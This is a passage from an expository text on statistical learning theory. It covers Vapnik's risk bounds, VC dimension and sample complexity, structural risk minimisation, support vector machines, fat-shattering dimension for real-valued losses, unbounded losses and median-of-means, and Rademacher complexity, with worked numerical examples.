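Let all losses lie between 0 and B. If the losses take only the values 0 and 1, d is the VC dimension of the loss class, which in classification equals that of the classifiers. For other losses, d is the dimension of the 0/1 functions that show whether l(h, z) exceeds a level β, for all h and β. Vapnik's bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all hypotheses simultaneously:

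R(h) ≤ R_n(h) + (Bκ/2) · (1 + √(1 + 4R_n(h)/(Bκ))),

where κ = 4 [d (ln(2n/d) + 1) − ln(δ/4)] / n.

The expression d (ln(2n/d) + 1) is the logarithm of the Sauer–Shelah bound for a double sample of 2n points. The rest of the formula comes from dividing the gap R(h) − R_n(h) by √R(h). An error rate near zero fluctuates less from sample to sample than one near ½, so the gap can be bounded more tightly for hypotheses with low risk. Vapnik's version of the ghost-sample argument for this ratio gives R(h) − R_n(h) ≤ √(Bκ R(h)), and solving this quadratic inequality for R(h) gives the bound.

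Take half-spaces in 10 dimensions, so d = 11, with n = 10,000, δ = 0.05, B = 1 and an empirical risk of 0.05. Then:

- d (ln(2n/d) + 1) = 11 × 8.506 ≈ 93.6
- −ln(δ/4) ≈ 4.4
- κ ≈ 4 × 97.9 / 10,000 ≈ 0.0392
- the added term is 0.0196 × (1 + √6.105) ≈ 0.068.

The guaranteed risk is about 0.118. The corresponding bound without the division by √R(h) adds the same amount, (B/2)√κ ≈ 0.099, to the empirical risk of every hypothesis, which gives 0.149 here. The first bound's advantage is larger when the empirical risk is zero, because it is then Bκ, or about 0.039.

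The guarantee is weak for small samples. With 1,000 examples and the same empirical risk, the bound rises to about 0.38. The bound must also hold for every distribution, so the actual risk may be much closer to 0.05.

### Finite dimension and the number of examples

A binary class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension d is finite. If d is finite, Π(2n) grows only polynomially in n, so the ghost-sample bound tends to zero at a rate that does not depend on the distribution.

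If d is infinite, no rule can learn the class. For any n, the class shatters some set of 2n points. Suppose inputs are drawn uniformly from this set and each point is labelled by a fair coin toss. After n examples, at least half of the points are unseen, and any rule's predictions on those points are wrong half of the time on average. The rule's expected risk, averaged over labellings, is therefore at least ¼, so it is at least ¼ for some labelling. Yet the class contains a hypothesis that matches this labelling and has zero risk.

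The dimension also determines how many examples are necessary. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, trace the history of the sharp result. For the worst class of dimension d, the number of examples that brings every gap below ε with probability 1 − δ is of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Vapnik and Chervonenkis's original argument had d log(1/ε) in place of d. Results by Richard Dudley, David Haussler and Michel Talagrand made it possible to remove the logarithm. Haussler showed that, for some constant C, (C/ε)^d functions are enough to approximate every function in the class up to disagreements on a fraction ε of the points, however many points there are. Dudley's method, *chaining*, approximates each function in successively finer steps and bounds the error of each step separately, which gives a tighter bound than a single union bound at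 the finest scale.

This rate is a worst case over distributions. According to *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, the best achievable excess risk is of order √(d/n) in general, but of order d/n, up to a logarithm, when some hypothesis in the class makes no errors. For d = 11 and an accuracy of ε = 0.05, the corresponding sample sizes are d/ε² = 4,400 and d/ε = 220, ignoring constants and logarithms, which shows how much more data label noise can require. If the labels are noisy but the probability of a positive label given the input stays away from 1/2, the rate lies between the two.

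### Structural risk minimisation

The sharp rate tells us how large a class a given sample can support, but a small class may contain no good hypothesis. *Structural risk minimisation* (SRM), which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, lets the data settle this trade-off. In a version with weights, which Sterkenburg also uses, it works as follows:

1. Before seeing the data, fix a nested sequence of classes H_1 ⊂ H_2 ⊂ …, each with a finite VC dimension d_j, and positive weights w_j that add up to at most 1.
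2. Find a hypothesis with the smallest empirical risk in each class.
3. Add to its empirical risk the bound on the gap for that class, with δ replaced by w_jδ.
4. Return the hypothesis for which the sum is smallest.

The weights divide the permitted probability of failure δ among the classes, so that all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. They add little to the penalty, which is of order √((d_j + ln(1/w_j) + ln(1/δ))/n). With w_j = 2^(−j), the extra term ln(1/w_j) is only about 0.7j.

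Suppose we have 10,000 messages and a list of 100 features, in an order that we fixed in advance. The three classes are half-spaces that use the first 2, the first 10 and all 100 features. Each has weight 1/3, and δ is 0.05. With some invented empirical risks, Vapnik's bound gives:

| Features | VC dimension | Empirical risk | Added term | Guaranteed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.048 | 0.168 |
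| 10 | 11 | 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.119 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.01 | 0.266 | 0.276 |

SRM chooses the second class, while ERM on the largest class would choose the third. But the third classifier could still be the best, because its guarantee of 0.276 is only an upper bound and its risk could be much lower. Sterkenburg notes that a separate validation sample may be preferable when data are plentiful. With 1,000 held-out messages, the finite-class bound from the previous section gives a gap between held-out error and risk of at most 0.049 for all three classifiers, whatever their VC dimensions.

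What SRM guarantees is that its choice does nearly as well as if someone had revealed the right class in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, its risk is at most

R(h) + 2 · (penalty of H_j)

for every class H_j and every h in it, where the penalty bounds the gap in both directions. Because the learner does not know which class gives the smallest value, the literature calls this an *oracle bound*.

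SRM can also be consistent when the union of the classes has infinite VC dimension. In Vapnik's theorem, a learner minimises empirical risk in a class H_j(n) whose index grows with the sample size n. Let d_j be the VC dimension of H_j and B_j a bound on its losses. The risk converges to the lowest risk in the whole set of hypotheses if the union can approximate every hypothesis in that set and B_j² d_j ln n / n tends to zero for j = j(n). The rate depends on how well the classes approximate the best hypothesis. If d_j = j, the losses have a common bound and the approximation error falls like j^(−c), the best choice is j(n) ≈ (n/ln n)^(1/(2c+1)), and the excess risk falls like (ln n/n)^(c/(2c+1)). For c = 1 this is roughly n^(−1/3).

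Consistency alone is a weak guarantee, since convergence may be arbitrarily slow. Sterkenburg emphasises a stronger property, *nonuniform learnability*, which allows the number of examples needed to depend on the hypothesis we want to match but not on the distribution P. A class has this property exactly when it is a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension, and SRM then achieves it. The memorisers from the previous section, which answer 1 except on a finite list, form such a union, because those with at most j exceptions have VC dimension j. The number of examples ERM needs for this class depends on P, whereas the number SRM needs depends only on the length of the list for the memoriser we want to match.

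The theory does not determine which nested sequence to choose. Sterkenburg compares SRM on straight lines and quadratic curves in the plane with ERM on all the quadratic curves. The lines have VC dimension 3 and the quadratic curves have VC dimension 6. SRM has the better guarantee if the best curve is a line, and a slightly worse one otherwise, because the weights loosen its bound.

### Support vector machines

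SRM minimises the sum of the empirical risk and the penalty, and Vapnik describes two practical strategies for keeping this sum small. The designer of a neural network fixes the architecture, which also fixes the penalty, and then minimises the empirical risk. A support vector machine instead holds the empirical risk at zero and minimises the penalty.

For labels y_i = ±1 that some hyperplane separates without error, the method minimises ‖w‖² subject to

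y_i (⟨w, x_i⟩ − b) ≥ 1 for every example.

The distance from the resulting hyperplane to the nearest example is 1/‖w‖, so minimising ‖w‖ maximises the margin. The nested classes are the hyperplanes with ‖w‖² ≤ c_1, ‖w‖² ≤ c_2 and so on. By the margin theorem, the VC dimension of the jth class is at most about r²c_j + 1.

This bound does not involve the number of coordinates, so the method can first map the inputs into a space with many more dimensions. For example, to separate points in k dimensions with a quadratic surface, we can map each point to its coordinates, their squares and their pairwise products, and look for a hyperplane in the new space. This takes k(k + 3)/2 features, or 20,300 for k = 200, and polynomials of degree 4 or 5 need on the order of a billion. In 1992 Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vapnik observed that the method needs only the inner products between mapped inputs,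 which it can often compute without constructing the features.

When no hyperplane separates the data, each example may violate its constraint by an amount ξ_i ≥ 0, and the method minimises ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_i for a chosen constant C. Corinna Cortes and Vapnik presented this extension in *Support Vector Networks* (1995). The sum Σ ξ_i is the total hinge loss, so the formula again combines a loss on the data with a penalty for capacity.

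Weight decay in neural networks has the same form, and Vapnik treats it as SRM over networks whose weight vector has a bounded length. In 1991 he reported results on handwritten and printed digits from the US postal service, with 9,709 training and 2,007 test images. A network trained by ERM misclassified 5.1% of the test images. The same architecture misclassified 4.1% with a special form of weight decay and 3.95% with a smoothing transformation of the inputs. The improvement with weight decay is about 20 images. The theory predicts an improvement, but this result does not show that the VC bound was the reason for it.

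### The margin is known only after the data

The guarantee for SRM requires fixing the classes before seeing the data. Otherwise a learner could pick a hypothesis that fits the sample perfectly, put it alone in the first class, and return it with almost no penalty, because a class with one hypothesis has VC dimension 0.

The support vector machine seems to break this rule. The margin theorem applies to hyperplanes that keep a distance ρ from the points in question, but the sample determines which hyperplanes do so and for what ρ. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf observe that we have to read the margin bound as a conditional statement: the guarantee would hold if we had known that the classifier would have margin ρ. We cannot use the class of all hyperplanes in the feature space instead, because its VC dimension can be infinite, as Burges shows in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern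 Recognition*.

John Shawe-Taylor and colleagues answered the objection in 1998 with a data-dependent form of SRM. The learner fixes in advance a measure of how "lucky" a sample is for a hypothesis, such as the margin, and the hierarchy of classes then depends on the sample. The measure's value on the real sample must indicate, with high probability, how many patterns equally lucky hypotheses can produce on the real and ghost samples together. The ghost-sample argument then holds with that number of patterns.

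Von Luxburg and Schölkopf illustrate luckiness with thresholds on [0, 1] and noiseless labels. If the nearest examples on either side of the boundary are close together, there is little uncertainty about where the boundary lies. There is more uncertainty if they are far apart, but the VC bound is the same in both cases.

For hyperplanes, they give a margin bound of the following form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

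R(h) ≤ ν(h) + √( (c/n) [ (r²/ρ²) (ln n)² + ln(1/δ) ] ),

where ν(h) is the fraction of training examples that h misclassifies or that lie closer than ρ, and c is a constant. To use the margin that actually occurs, the learner can fix a list of values in advance, such as r, r/2, r/4 and so on, and divide δ among them as in SRM. This makes the argument valid, but not necessarily useful. With ρ = r/10 and n = 10,000, the square root is already about 0.92 if c = 1.

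Another guarantee, which avoids the objection, uses the number of *support vectors*, the training examples that lie exactly on the margin. Only these examples determine the hyperplane. If we remove any other example and train again, we get the same hyperplane, which classifies the removed example correctly. The expected risk after training on n − 1 examples is therefore at most the expected number of support vectors among n examples, divided by n. In Vapnik's experiments, support vectors made up 3% to 5% of the training data. The result holds for separable data and only on average over samples, so it doesn't bound the risk for a particular sample.

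Later work extended the idea beyond margins. *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes* defines a complexity measure for classes that depend on the sample and proves that SRM over hierarchies of such classes is consistent. *Model Selection and Error Estimation* gives a more general reason to base the penalty on the data, because a bound that holds for every distribution may be far too loose for the one at hand. The guarantees in *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* (2025) do not require prior weights. They use an effective dimension that can be finite for a given distribution and sample size even when the VC dimension is infinite.

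### Statistical invariants

SRM reduces the set of admissible functions by limiting its capacity. In *Rethinking statistical learning theory* (2019), Vapnik and Rauf Izmailov proposed to reduce it further with *statistical invariants*. The learner looks for a function f(x) that estimates the probability of label 1, and chooses some functions ψ that describe relevant properties of the inputs. It then admits only those f that satisfy

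(1/n) Σ ψ(x_i) f(x_i) = (1/n) Σ ψ(x_i) y_i

for each ψ. With ψ(x) = 1, for example, the average predicted probability must equal the observed frequency of label 1. If ψ measures the symmetry of a handwritten digit, the predictions must reproduce the observed relation between symmetry and the label. The true conditional probability satisfies these equations in expectation, so on a large sample a well-chosen invariant removes many poor candidates while keeping good ones. Choosing ψ requires knowledge of the problem, just as choosing the nested classes does in SRM.

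## How is capacity measured for regression and other real-valued losses?

The VC dimension counts patterns of 0s and 1s, but a squared loss can take any value in a range. Vapnik's bound for bounded losses gets round this by cutting each loss at every level β, which gives functions that are 1 where l(h, z) > β and 0 elsewhere, and using their VC dimension. This works because, if the losses lie between 0 and B, the cuts determine the loss completely:

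l(h, z) = ∫₀^B 1[l(h, z) > β] dβ.

Taking means on both sides shows that the generalisation gap of h is an integral, over β, of the difference between the true probability and the observed frequency of the event l(h, z) > β. The gap is therefore at most B times the largest such difference, so uniform convergence for the 0/1 functions implies uniform convergence for the losses. For linear functions of k coordinates the dimension is k + 1, as Vapnik notes, because the points where a linear function exceeds a given level form a half-space.

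David Pollard's *pseudo-dimension* is closely related to Vapnik's dimension. Each point z_i has its own level r_i, which stays the same for all patterns. The class shatters the points if, for every pattern, some function is at or above r_i wherever the pattern has a 1 and below r_i wherever it has a 0. Vapnik's version uses a single level for all the points, but that level may change from pattern to pattern. Neither dimension bounds the other in general.

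Both can be infinite for a class that is easy to learn. *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability* (Alon, Ben-David and colleagues, 1997) gives the example of all functions h on the positive integers with 0 ≤ h(x) ≤ e^(−x). On the points 1, …, m, such a function can take the values 0 and e^(−m) in any combination, so cutting at half of e^(−m) produces every pattern. The class still converges uniformly, because these differences are tiny. If we ignore every input above 5, no mean changes by more than e^(−6), or about 0.0025, and the rest depends only on the frequencies of five inputs. Cutting at a level treats a difference of a billionth like a difference of one half, so a useful measure of capacity has to include a scale.

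### Covering numbers

The VC entropy for real-valued losses already depends on a tolerance, the ε of its ε-nets. The *covering number* N(ε, n) is the size of the smallest *cover* for the worst choice of n points, where a cover is an ε-net whose functions need not belong to the class. The tolerance can limit the largest difference between functions on the n points, as it does in the VC entropy, or it can limit the root mean square or mean absolute difference. Limiting the largest difference is the strictest requirement, so a cover in that sense is also a cover in the other two.

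Covering numbers replace the growth function in the ghost-sample argument. For losses between 0 and 1 and n ≥ 2/ε², the 1997 paper uses a bound of this form:

P( sup |R(h) − R_n(h)| > ε ) ≤ 12n · N(ε/6, 2n) · exp(−ε²n/36).

The right-hand side tends to zero if ln N(ε/6, 2n) grows more slowly than n. We still need a counterpart of the VC dimension, a single number from which we can tell whether it does.

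### The fat-shattering dimension

Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire introduced this number to learning theory in the early 1990s. A class *γ-shatters* the points x_1, …, x_d if there are levels r_1, …, r_d such that, for every pattern of 0s and 1s, some function f in the class satisfies

f(x_i) ≥ r_i + γ/2 where the pattern has a 1, and f(x_i) ≤ r_i − γ/2 where it has a 0.

The *fat-shattering dimension* at scale γ is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters. It never increases as γ grows. For 0/1 functions and any γ up to 1, it equals the VC dimension.

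Papers define γ differently. The 1997 paper and *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension* (Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice, 2023) require a distance of γ on each side of the level, so the gap between high and low values is 2γ. In the definition above, which the 2026 papers use, the whole gap is γ. The constants below follow this definition, and those from the older papers need converting to it.

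In the example with h(x) ≤ e^(−x), a point x can belong to a γ-shattered set only if e^(−x) ≥ γ. The dimension is therefore ln(1/γ), rounded down, which is 4 for γ = 0.01 and 6 for γ = 0.001.

A more practical class consists of the curves on a line with values in [0, 1] whose total rise and fall is at most V (functions of bounded variation). Suppose they γ-shatter d points. Take one curve f for the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, … and another curve g for the opposite pattern. Between the first two points, f falls by at least r_1 − r_2 + γ and g rises by at least r_2 − r_1 + γ. The levels cancel in the sum, so f and g together move by at least 2γ. The same holds for each of the d − 1 neighbouring pairs, while the total movement of the two curves is at most 2V. Hence

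d ≤ 1 + V/γ.

Curves that switch between ½ + γ/2 and ½ − γ/2 reach this bound, rounded down to a whole number. For V = 2 the dimension is 21 at γ = 0.1 and 201 at γ = 0.01. The pseudo-dimension is infinite because V/γ grows without limit as γ shrinks to zero.

For linear functions ⟨w, x⟩ with ‖w‖ ≤ W and inputs in a ball of radius r, the coin-tossing argument for hyperplanes with a margin gives d ≤ 4W²r²/γ². With W = r = 1 and γ = 0.1, the bound is 400, however many coordinates the inputs have.

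### When a real-valued class converges uniformly

The 1997 theorem is that, for a class of functions with values in a bounded interval, sample averages converge uniformly to expectations, at a rate common to all distributions, exactly when the class's fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale γ > 0.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose the dimension is infinite at some γ. For any n, the class γ-shatters a set of far more than n points. Let P be uniform on this set. For any sample of n points, some function in the class is low on the sampled points and high on the others. Its sample mean lies below its true mean by almost γ, apart from the ordinary sampling error in the mean of the levels r_i. More data does not close this gap, because the class γ-shatters a larger set for any larger n.

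For the converse, Alon and colleagues round the function values to a grid and extend the Sauer–Shelah bound to functions with finitely many values. If the dimension is finite at a scale proportional to ε, ln N(ε, n) grows at most like (ln n)², far slower than n. They conjectured that the true order is ln n for every class that converges uniformly. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* and showed that (ln n)² growth is sometimes unavoidable, up to lower-order terms, for classes whose dimension is infinite at fine scales.

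### The best possible error at one scale

If we know only that the dimension is finite at one particular scale γ, we cannot in general guarantee an error below γ. For example, the class of all functions with values strictly between 0 and γ has dimension 0 at scale γ, but it contains a function that is close to 0 on the sample and close to γ everywhere else. The natural target is therefore an error of γ + ε, where ε shrinks as the sample grows.

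Earlier bounds were looser in the scale, the number of examples, or both. The 1997 proof gives an error of up to 12γ. For functions between 0 and 1, γ = 0.1 makes that 1.2, which guarantees nothing. In 1998, Peter Bartlett and Philip Long reduced the factor from 12 to any number above 2. (In 2023, in *Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions*, they repaired a flaw in the proof of another theorem from the 1998 paper.) The 1997 and 1998 bounds also had extra logarithms in the sample size. Colomboni and colleagues removed the logarithms, but their error is again a constant multiple of γ. In May 2026, Aiyer and colleagues reached an error of γ + ε, but their bound has logarithms.

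In October 2026 Alon and colleagues obtained the best scale and the best rate together. Let the functions take values in [−1, 1], and let d be their dimension at scale γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every sample mean is within γ + ε of its expectation once the number of examples is of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

This is the rate for 0/1 functions with d in place of the VC dimension, and some classes need at least this order of examples. For the curves with V = 1, setting γ = ε = 0.05 gives d = 21, so a total error of 0.1 requires about 24/0.0025 = 9,600 examples, times an unspecified constant.

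The theorem uses the dimension at only one scale, so it can require more examples than necessary for a class whose dimension is finite at every scale. For these curves, it requires on the order of V/ε³ examples as the target error ε shrinks, while chaining through ever finer scales reduces this to order V/ε².

Predicting nearly as well as the best function in a class is easier than estimating the mean of every function in it. Aiyer and colleagues prove that uniform convergence with error γ + ε is possible exactly when some learner can come within γ/2 + ε of the lowest mean absolute error in the class. An example of the factor of two is the class of functions with values between 0 and γ, where the constant prediction γ/2 is within γ/2 of every function without any data.

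### How the 2026 proof works

In their proof, Alon and colleagues first construct small covers with a root mean square radius just above γ/2. They do this by refining a cover step by step, adapting a method of Aiyer and colleagues. The usual method doubles the radius because it picks functions that are far apart until no more fit.

Each step starts with a cover in which some function g is within γ/2 + s of f at nearly all sample points. A point is "up" if f exceeds g by at least γ/2 there, "down" if f is below g by at least γ/2, and blank otherwise. As f varies with g fixed, these partial patterns have VC dimension at most d, because any points on which they show every combination of "up" and "down" are γ-shattered by the original class. There is therefore a short list of complete patterns, with no blanks, such that each partial pattern agrees with one of them at nearly all of its marked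 points. Moving g by s/2 at each point, in the direction given by the matching pattern, reduces the error bound to γ/2 + s/2. Either direction is safe at a blank point, since the error there was below γ/2. Repeating this step about log(1/ε) times gives a cover of radius γ/2 + ε. The logarithm of its size is of order d log³(1/ε), regardless of the sample size.

The second part is chaining through finer and finer covers. If successive covers have radii R and r, two successive approximations of the same function can be as much as R + r apart. This distance normally tends to zero, but here the radii stop shrinking at γ/2, so it can remain as large as γ. The classical form of the argument would give an error of 4γ.

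Aligning the covers solves this. The functions that lie both within R of y and within r of x all lie in a ball of radius r whose centre is at most √(R² − r²) from y. For R = 0.06 and r = 0.05, this reduces the largest step from 0.11 to about 0.033, and the bound tends to zero as R approaches r. Alon and colleagues credit ChatGPT with this lemma. The steps now add up to a term of order √(d/n), plus γ/2 for the final approximation. The ghost-sample argument doubles the γ/2 to γ.

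### From predictors to squared losses

In regression we usually know the capacity of the predictors h(x), while the theorems need the capacity of the losses (h(x) − y)². If predictions and outputs lie in [0, 1], then for any two predictions s and t,

|(s − y)² − (t − y)²| ≤ 2|s − t|.

An ε/2-cover of the predictors therefore gives an ε-cover of their losses that is no larger. The same argument works for any loss that changes at most L times as fast as the prediction, with ε/L in place of ε/2. For absolute error, L is 1. The log loss has no such L, because it becomes arbitrarily steep as the predicted probability approaches zero.

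A bounded class of predictors is learnable under squared loss if its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. The 1997 paper shows that this condition is also necessary when the labels are 0 or 1 and the learner must predict their probabilities with a predictor from the class.

### Why regression can beat 1/√n

Uniform convergence bounds the error in estimating each risk, which is typically of order 1/√n even for a single hypothesis, but ERM only needs to compare risks. If the hypotheses are the constants in [0, 1], ERM under squared loss returns the sample mean of y, whose expected excess risk is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of y. With n = 10,000 and σ = 0.5, that is 0.000025, while 1/√n is 0.01. The excess risk is so much smaller because most of the noise in the losses is common to all the constants and cancels in the comparison.

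The general argument needs a *convex* class, one that contains every weighted average of its members. Let h* be the best hypothesis. Moving from h* towards h cannot lower the risk at first, and the risk is a quadratic function of how far we move, with leading coefficient E(h − h*)². Therefore

E(h(x) − h*(x))² ≤ R(h) − R(h*).

By the inequality for squared losses, the difference between the losses of h and h* is at most 2|h(x) − h*(x)|, so its variance is at most four times the excess risk u. The average difference on the sample fluctuates by about 2√(u/n), and h can have a lower average loss on the sample than h* only if this fluctuation is at least u, which means u ≤ 4/n. For a class whose covering numbers grow like (1/ε)^d, a union bound over the cover raises this limit on u to order d/n, up to a logarithm.

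For richer classes, the best rate comes from choosing the radius ε of a cover so that ε² matches the logarithm of the cover's size, divided by the sample size n. For curves with total variation at most V, that logarithm is of order V/ε. Setting ε² = V/(εn) gives an excess risk of order (V/n)^(2/3), which is about 0.002 when V = 1 and n = 10,000.

Without convexity, the fast rate can disappear. If the only hypotheses are the constants 0 and 1 and every label is 0 or 1, squared loss counts errors. When the two labels are almost equally likely, finding the more common one is as hard as it is in classification, and the worst-case excess risk is of order 1/√n.

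### Unbounded losses

All of these guarantees assume bounded losses, but squared loss is unbounded even with ordinary normal noise. Without a bound, no guarantee can hold for every distribution, even for a single hypothesis. Suppose a loss is 1,000,000 with probability 1 in 100,000 and zero otherwise. Its risk is 10, but about 99% of samples of size 1,000 contain only zeros. Replacing the million with a larger number can make the risk as large as we like without changing those samples.

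Some condition has to limit how much of the risk can come from rare, huge losses. Vapnik requires numbers p > 1 and τ such that, for every h,

(E l(h, z)^p)^(1/p) ≤ τ · R(h).

The losses are non-negative, and the condition does not depend on their units of measurement. For example, if the prediction errors of every hypothesis are normal with mean zero, squared loss satisfies the condition for p = 4 with τ = 105^(1/4) ≈ 3.2, whatever the variances. When p > 2, large losses are rare enough for fast convergence. Convergence is slower when p is below 2, and it becomes arbitrarily slow as p approaches 1.

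For p > 2, Vapnik bounds the gap relative to the left-hand side of this condition, so that R(h) − R_n(h) ≤ aτ√κ · R(h). Here κ is the capacity term from the bound for bounded losses and a depends only on p. Solving for the risk gives

R(h) ≤ R_n(h) / (1 − aτ√κ),

provided that the denominator is positive. The bound multiplies the empirical risk instead of adding to it. For p = 4, a is about 1.14. With d = 11, δ = 0.05 and normal errors, the guaranteed risk is about 3.6 times the empirical risk for 10,000 examples, and 1.34 times for 100,000.

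These constants should be treated with caution because the proofs in both of Vapnik's books seem to be incorrect, according to *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013). The paper gives full proofs by a different method and, for p up to 2, confirms his bound up to a constant factor. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) lists other conditions that authors have used, such as an *envelope*, a single function with finite mean that lies above every loss in the class. Each of these conditions restricts P, which the setting otherwise leaves free.

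### Replacing the average

Heavy tails also make the sample average a poor estimate. If we know only that the variance is at most v, Chebyshev's inequality gives a sample size of v/(δε²) for estimating one mean. This dependence on δ can't be reduced to a logarithm for the average, but it can for the *median of means*, which splits the sample into K blocks of m examples, averages the loss in each block and takes the median of the K averages. One enormous loss then affects only one of these averages. A learner can choose the hypothesis with the smallest median of means instead of the smallest empirical risk.

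Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, prove a guarantee for all hypotheses at once. Suppose that E|l(h, z) − R(h)|^p ≤ v for every h and some p between 1 and 2, with 2 allowed. If N functions are enough to approximate the class in a suitable sense, every median of means is within ε of the risk, with probability 1 − δ, for a sample size of order

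(v/ε^p)^(1/(p−1)) · (ln N + ln(1/δ)).

For p = 2 this has the familiar 1/ε². For p = 1.5 it has 1/ε³, and for p = 1.1 it has 1/ε¹¹.

The proof applies the ghost-sample idea to blocks. If the estimate fails for some h, at least half of the block averages for h are wrong, while nearly all of those on a ghost sample are right. Swapping the real and ghost blocks in any pair doesn't change their joint distribution, so for a fixed function such an imbalance has probability at most exp(−K/50). The proof uses a second ghost sample in place of the unknown true mean. The cover only has to preserve the averages in most blocks, so it can be finite even for unbounded functions.

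Høgsgaard and Paudice apply the theorem to k-means and to linear regression with bounded weights and any continuous loss. As written, the regression theorem assumes that x and y are independent, in which case x could not help predict y. This looks like a mistake, since the size of the cover depends on the data only through the average magnitudes of x and y.

The constants, which they did not try to optimise, are far too large for practical use. The theorem requires at least 7,002 blocks and, for p = 2, at least 102,400 v/ε² examples in each block. With v = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is more than 70 billion examples in total.

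## What is Rademacher complexity, and how does it relate to the VC dimension?

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random noise on a sample. Draw n independent signs σ_1, …, σ_n, each +1 or −1 with probability ½. For a sample S = (z_1, …, z_n), the *empirical Rademacher complexity* of the loss class is

Rad_S = E_σ sup (1/n) [σ_1 l(h, z_1) + … + σ_n l(h, z_n)],

where the supremum runs over all h in H and E_σ averages over the signs only. The *expected Rademacher complexity* Rad_n is the mean of Rad_S over samples of size n from P. Some authors take absolute values inside the supremum or use 2/n in place of 1/n, so constants differ between papers.

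*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) motivates the signs by describing a way to estimate a hypothesis's generalisation gap. We could split the sample at random into two halves and compare the hypothesis's average losses on them. If σ_i is +1 for examples in one half and −1 for those in the other, the difference is (2/n) Σ σ_i l(h, z_i). When the complexity is high, for almost any split, some hypothesis does well on one half and badly on the other.

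A class with a single function has complexity 0, because the signs average out. If a class of 0/1 functions produces every pattern on the sample, the best function is 1 exactly where the sign is +1. The sum then equals the number of plus signs, which is half the sample size on average, so the complexity is ½. This is the maximum for losses between 0 and 1, while the maximum for functions with values ±1 is 1.

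Thresholds on a line lie between these extremes. For n distinct inputs in increasing order, each threshold rule gives the sum of the random signs up to its threshold, so the largest sum is the highest running total of n coin tosses. Its average is about √(2n/π) − ½, which is 24.7 for n = 1,000. Dividing by n gives a complexity of 0.025.

### The generalisation bound

Let all losses lie between 0 and 1, and let Φ be the largest value of R(h) − R_n(h) over the class. The proof that Φ is small has four steps.

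1. Replacing one example changes every empirical risk by at most 1/n, so it changes Φ by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function with such *bounded differences*, shows that Φ ≤ E Φ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. R(h) is the expected average loss on a ghost sample z′_1, …, z′_n. The supremum of an expectation is at most the expectation of the supremum, so E Φ ≤ E sup (1/n) Σ [l(h, z′_i) − l(h, z_i)].
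3. Swapping z_i and z′_i does not change their joint distribution, but it reverses the sign of the i-th difference. We can therefore multiply each difference by a random sign σ_i without changing the expectation. This step is *symmetrisation*.
4. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema. Splitting the real examples from the ghost examples leaves two terms, each equal to Rad_n.

Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class satisfies

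R(h) ≤ R_n(h) + 2 Rad_n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The learner cannot compute Rad_n without knowing P. But replacing one example also changes Rad_S by at most 1/n, so a second use of McDiarmid's inequality gives a version that depends only on the sample:

R(h) ≤ R_n(h) + 2 Rad_S + 3 √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, takes this second form from Peter Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson, who published it in 2002. He credits their work, and that of Vladimir Koltchinskii and Dmitry Panchenko, with making the method attractive to machine learning researchers.

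For thresholds with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the first form bounds the gap by about 0.09. Counting patterns gave 0.31, or 0.11 with Vapnik's better constants. The counting argument uses a union bound, which is loose for neighbouring thresholds. Symmetrisation keeps the supremum inside the expectation, so near-duplicate thresholds add almost nothing to the bound.

### A machine-checked proof

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) gives this proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. This version bounds the gap in both directions and uses the definition with absolute values.

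The work made explicit the hidden assumption that Φ is measurable. Φ is a supremum over possibly uncountably many hypotheses, so it may not be measurable, and E Φ is then undefined. Sonoda and colleagues first prove the theorem for countable classes. They then extend it to classes whose parameters have a countable dense subset and whose losses vary continuously with the parameters, because the supremum over that subset equals the supremum over the whole class. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026) addresses measurability for VC classes, also in Lean 4.

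### From patterns and covers to Rademacher complexity

The growth function bounds Rademacher complexity through *Massart's lemma*. Take N vectors (a_1, …, a_n), each with root mean square at most B. The average over the signs of the largest sum (1/n) Σ σ_i a_i is then at most

B √(2 ln N / n).

To prove this, let X be the sum for one vector. For any λ > 0, E exp(λX) is at most exp(λ²B²/(2n)), because the average of e^t and e^(−t) is at most e^(t²/2). The exponential of the largest sum is at most the total of all N exponentials, so exp(λ E max X) ≤ N exp(λ²B²/(2n)). Taking logarithms and choosing the λ that minimises the bound gives the lemma.

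For 0/1 losses, we can first subtract ½ from every loss, which leaves the complexity unchanged and makes B = ½. With at most Π(n) patterns and VC dimension d ≤ n, the lemma and the Sauer–Shelah bound give

Rad_S ≤ √(ln Π(n)/(2n)) ≤ √(d ln(en/d)/(2n)).

Massart's lemma ignores how close the vectors are to one another. Chaining takes account of this by applying the lemma to the small steps between successively finer covers. In the form that Sonoda and colleagues checked, the result is *Dudley's entropy integral*:

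Rad_S ≤ 4ε + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(u)) du, with u from ε to c/2.

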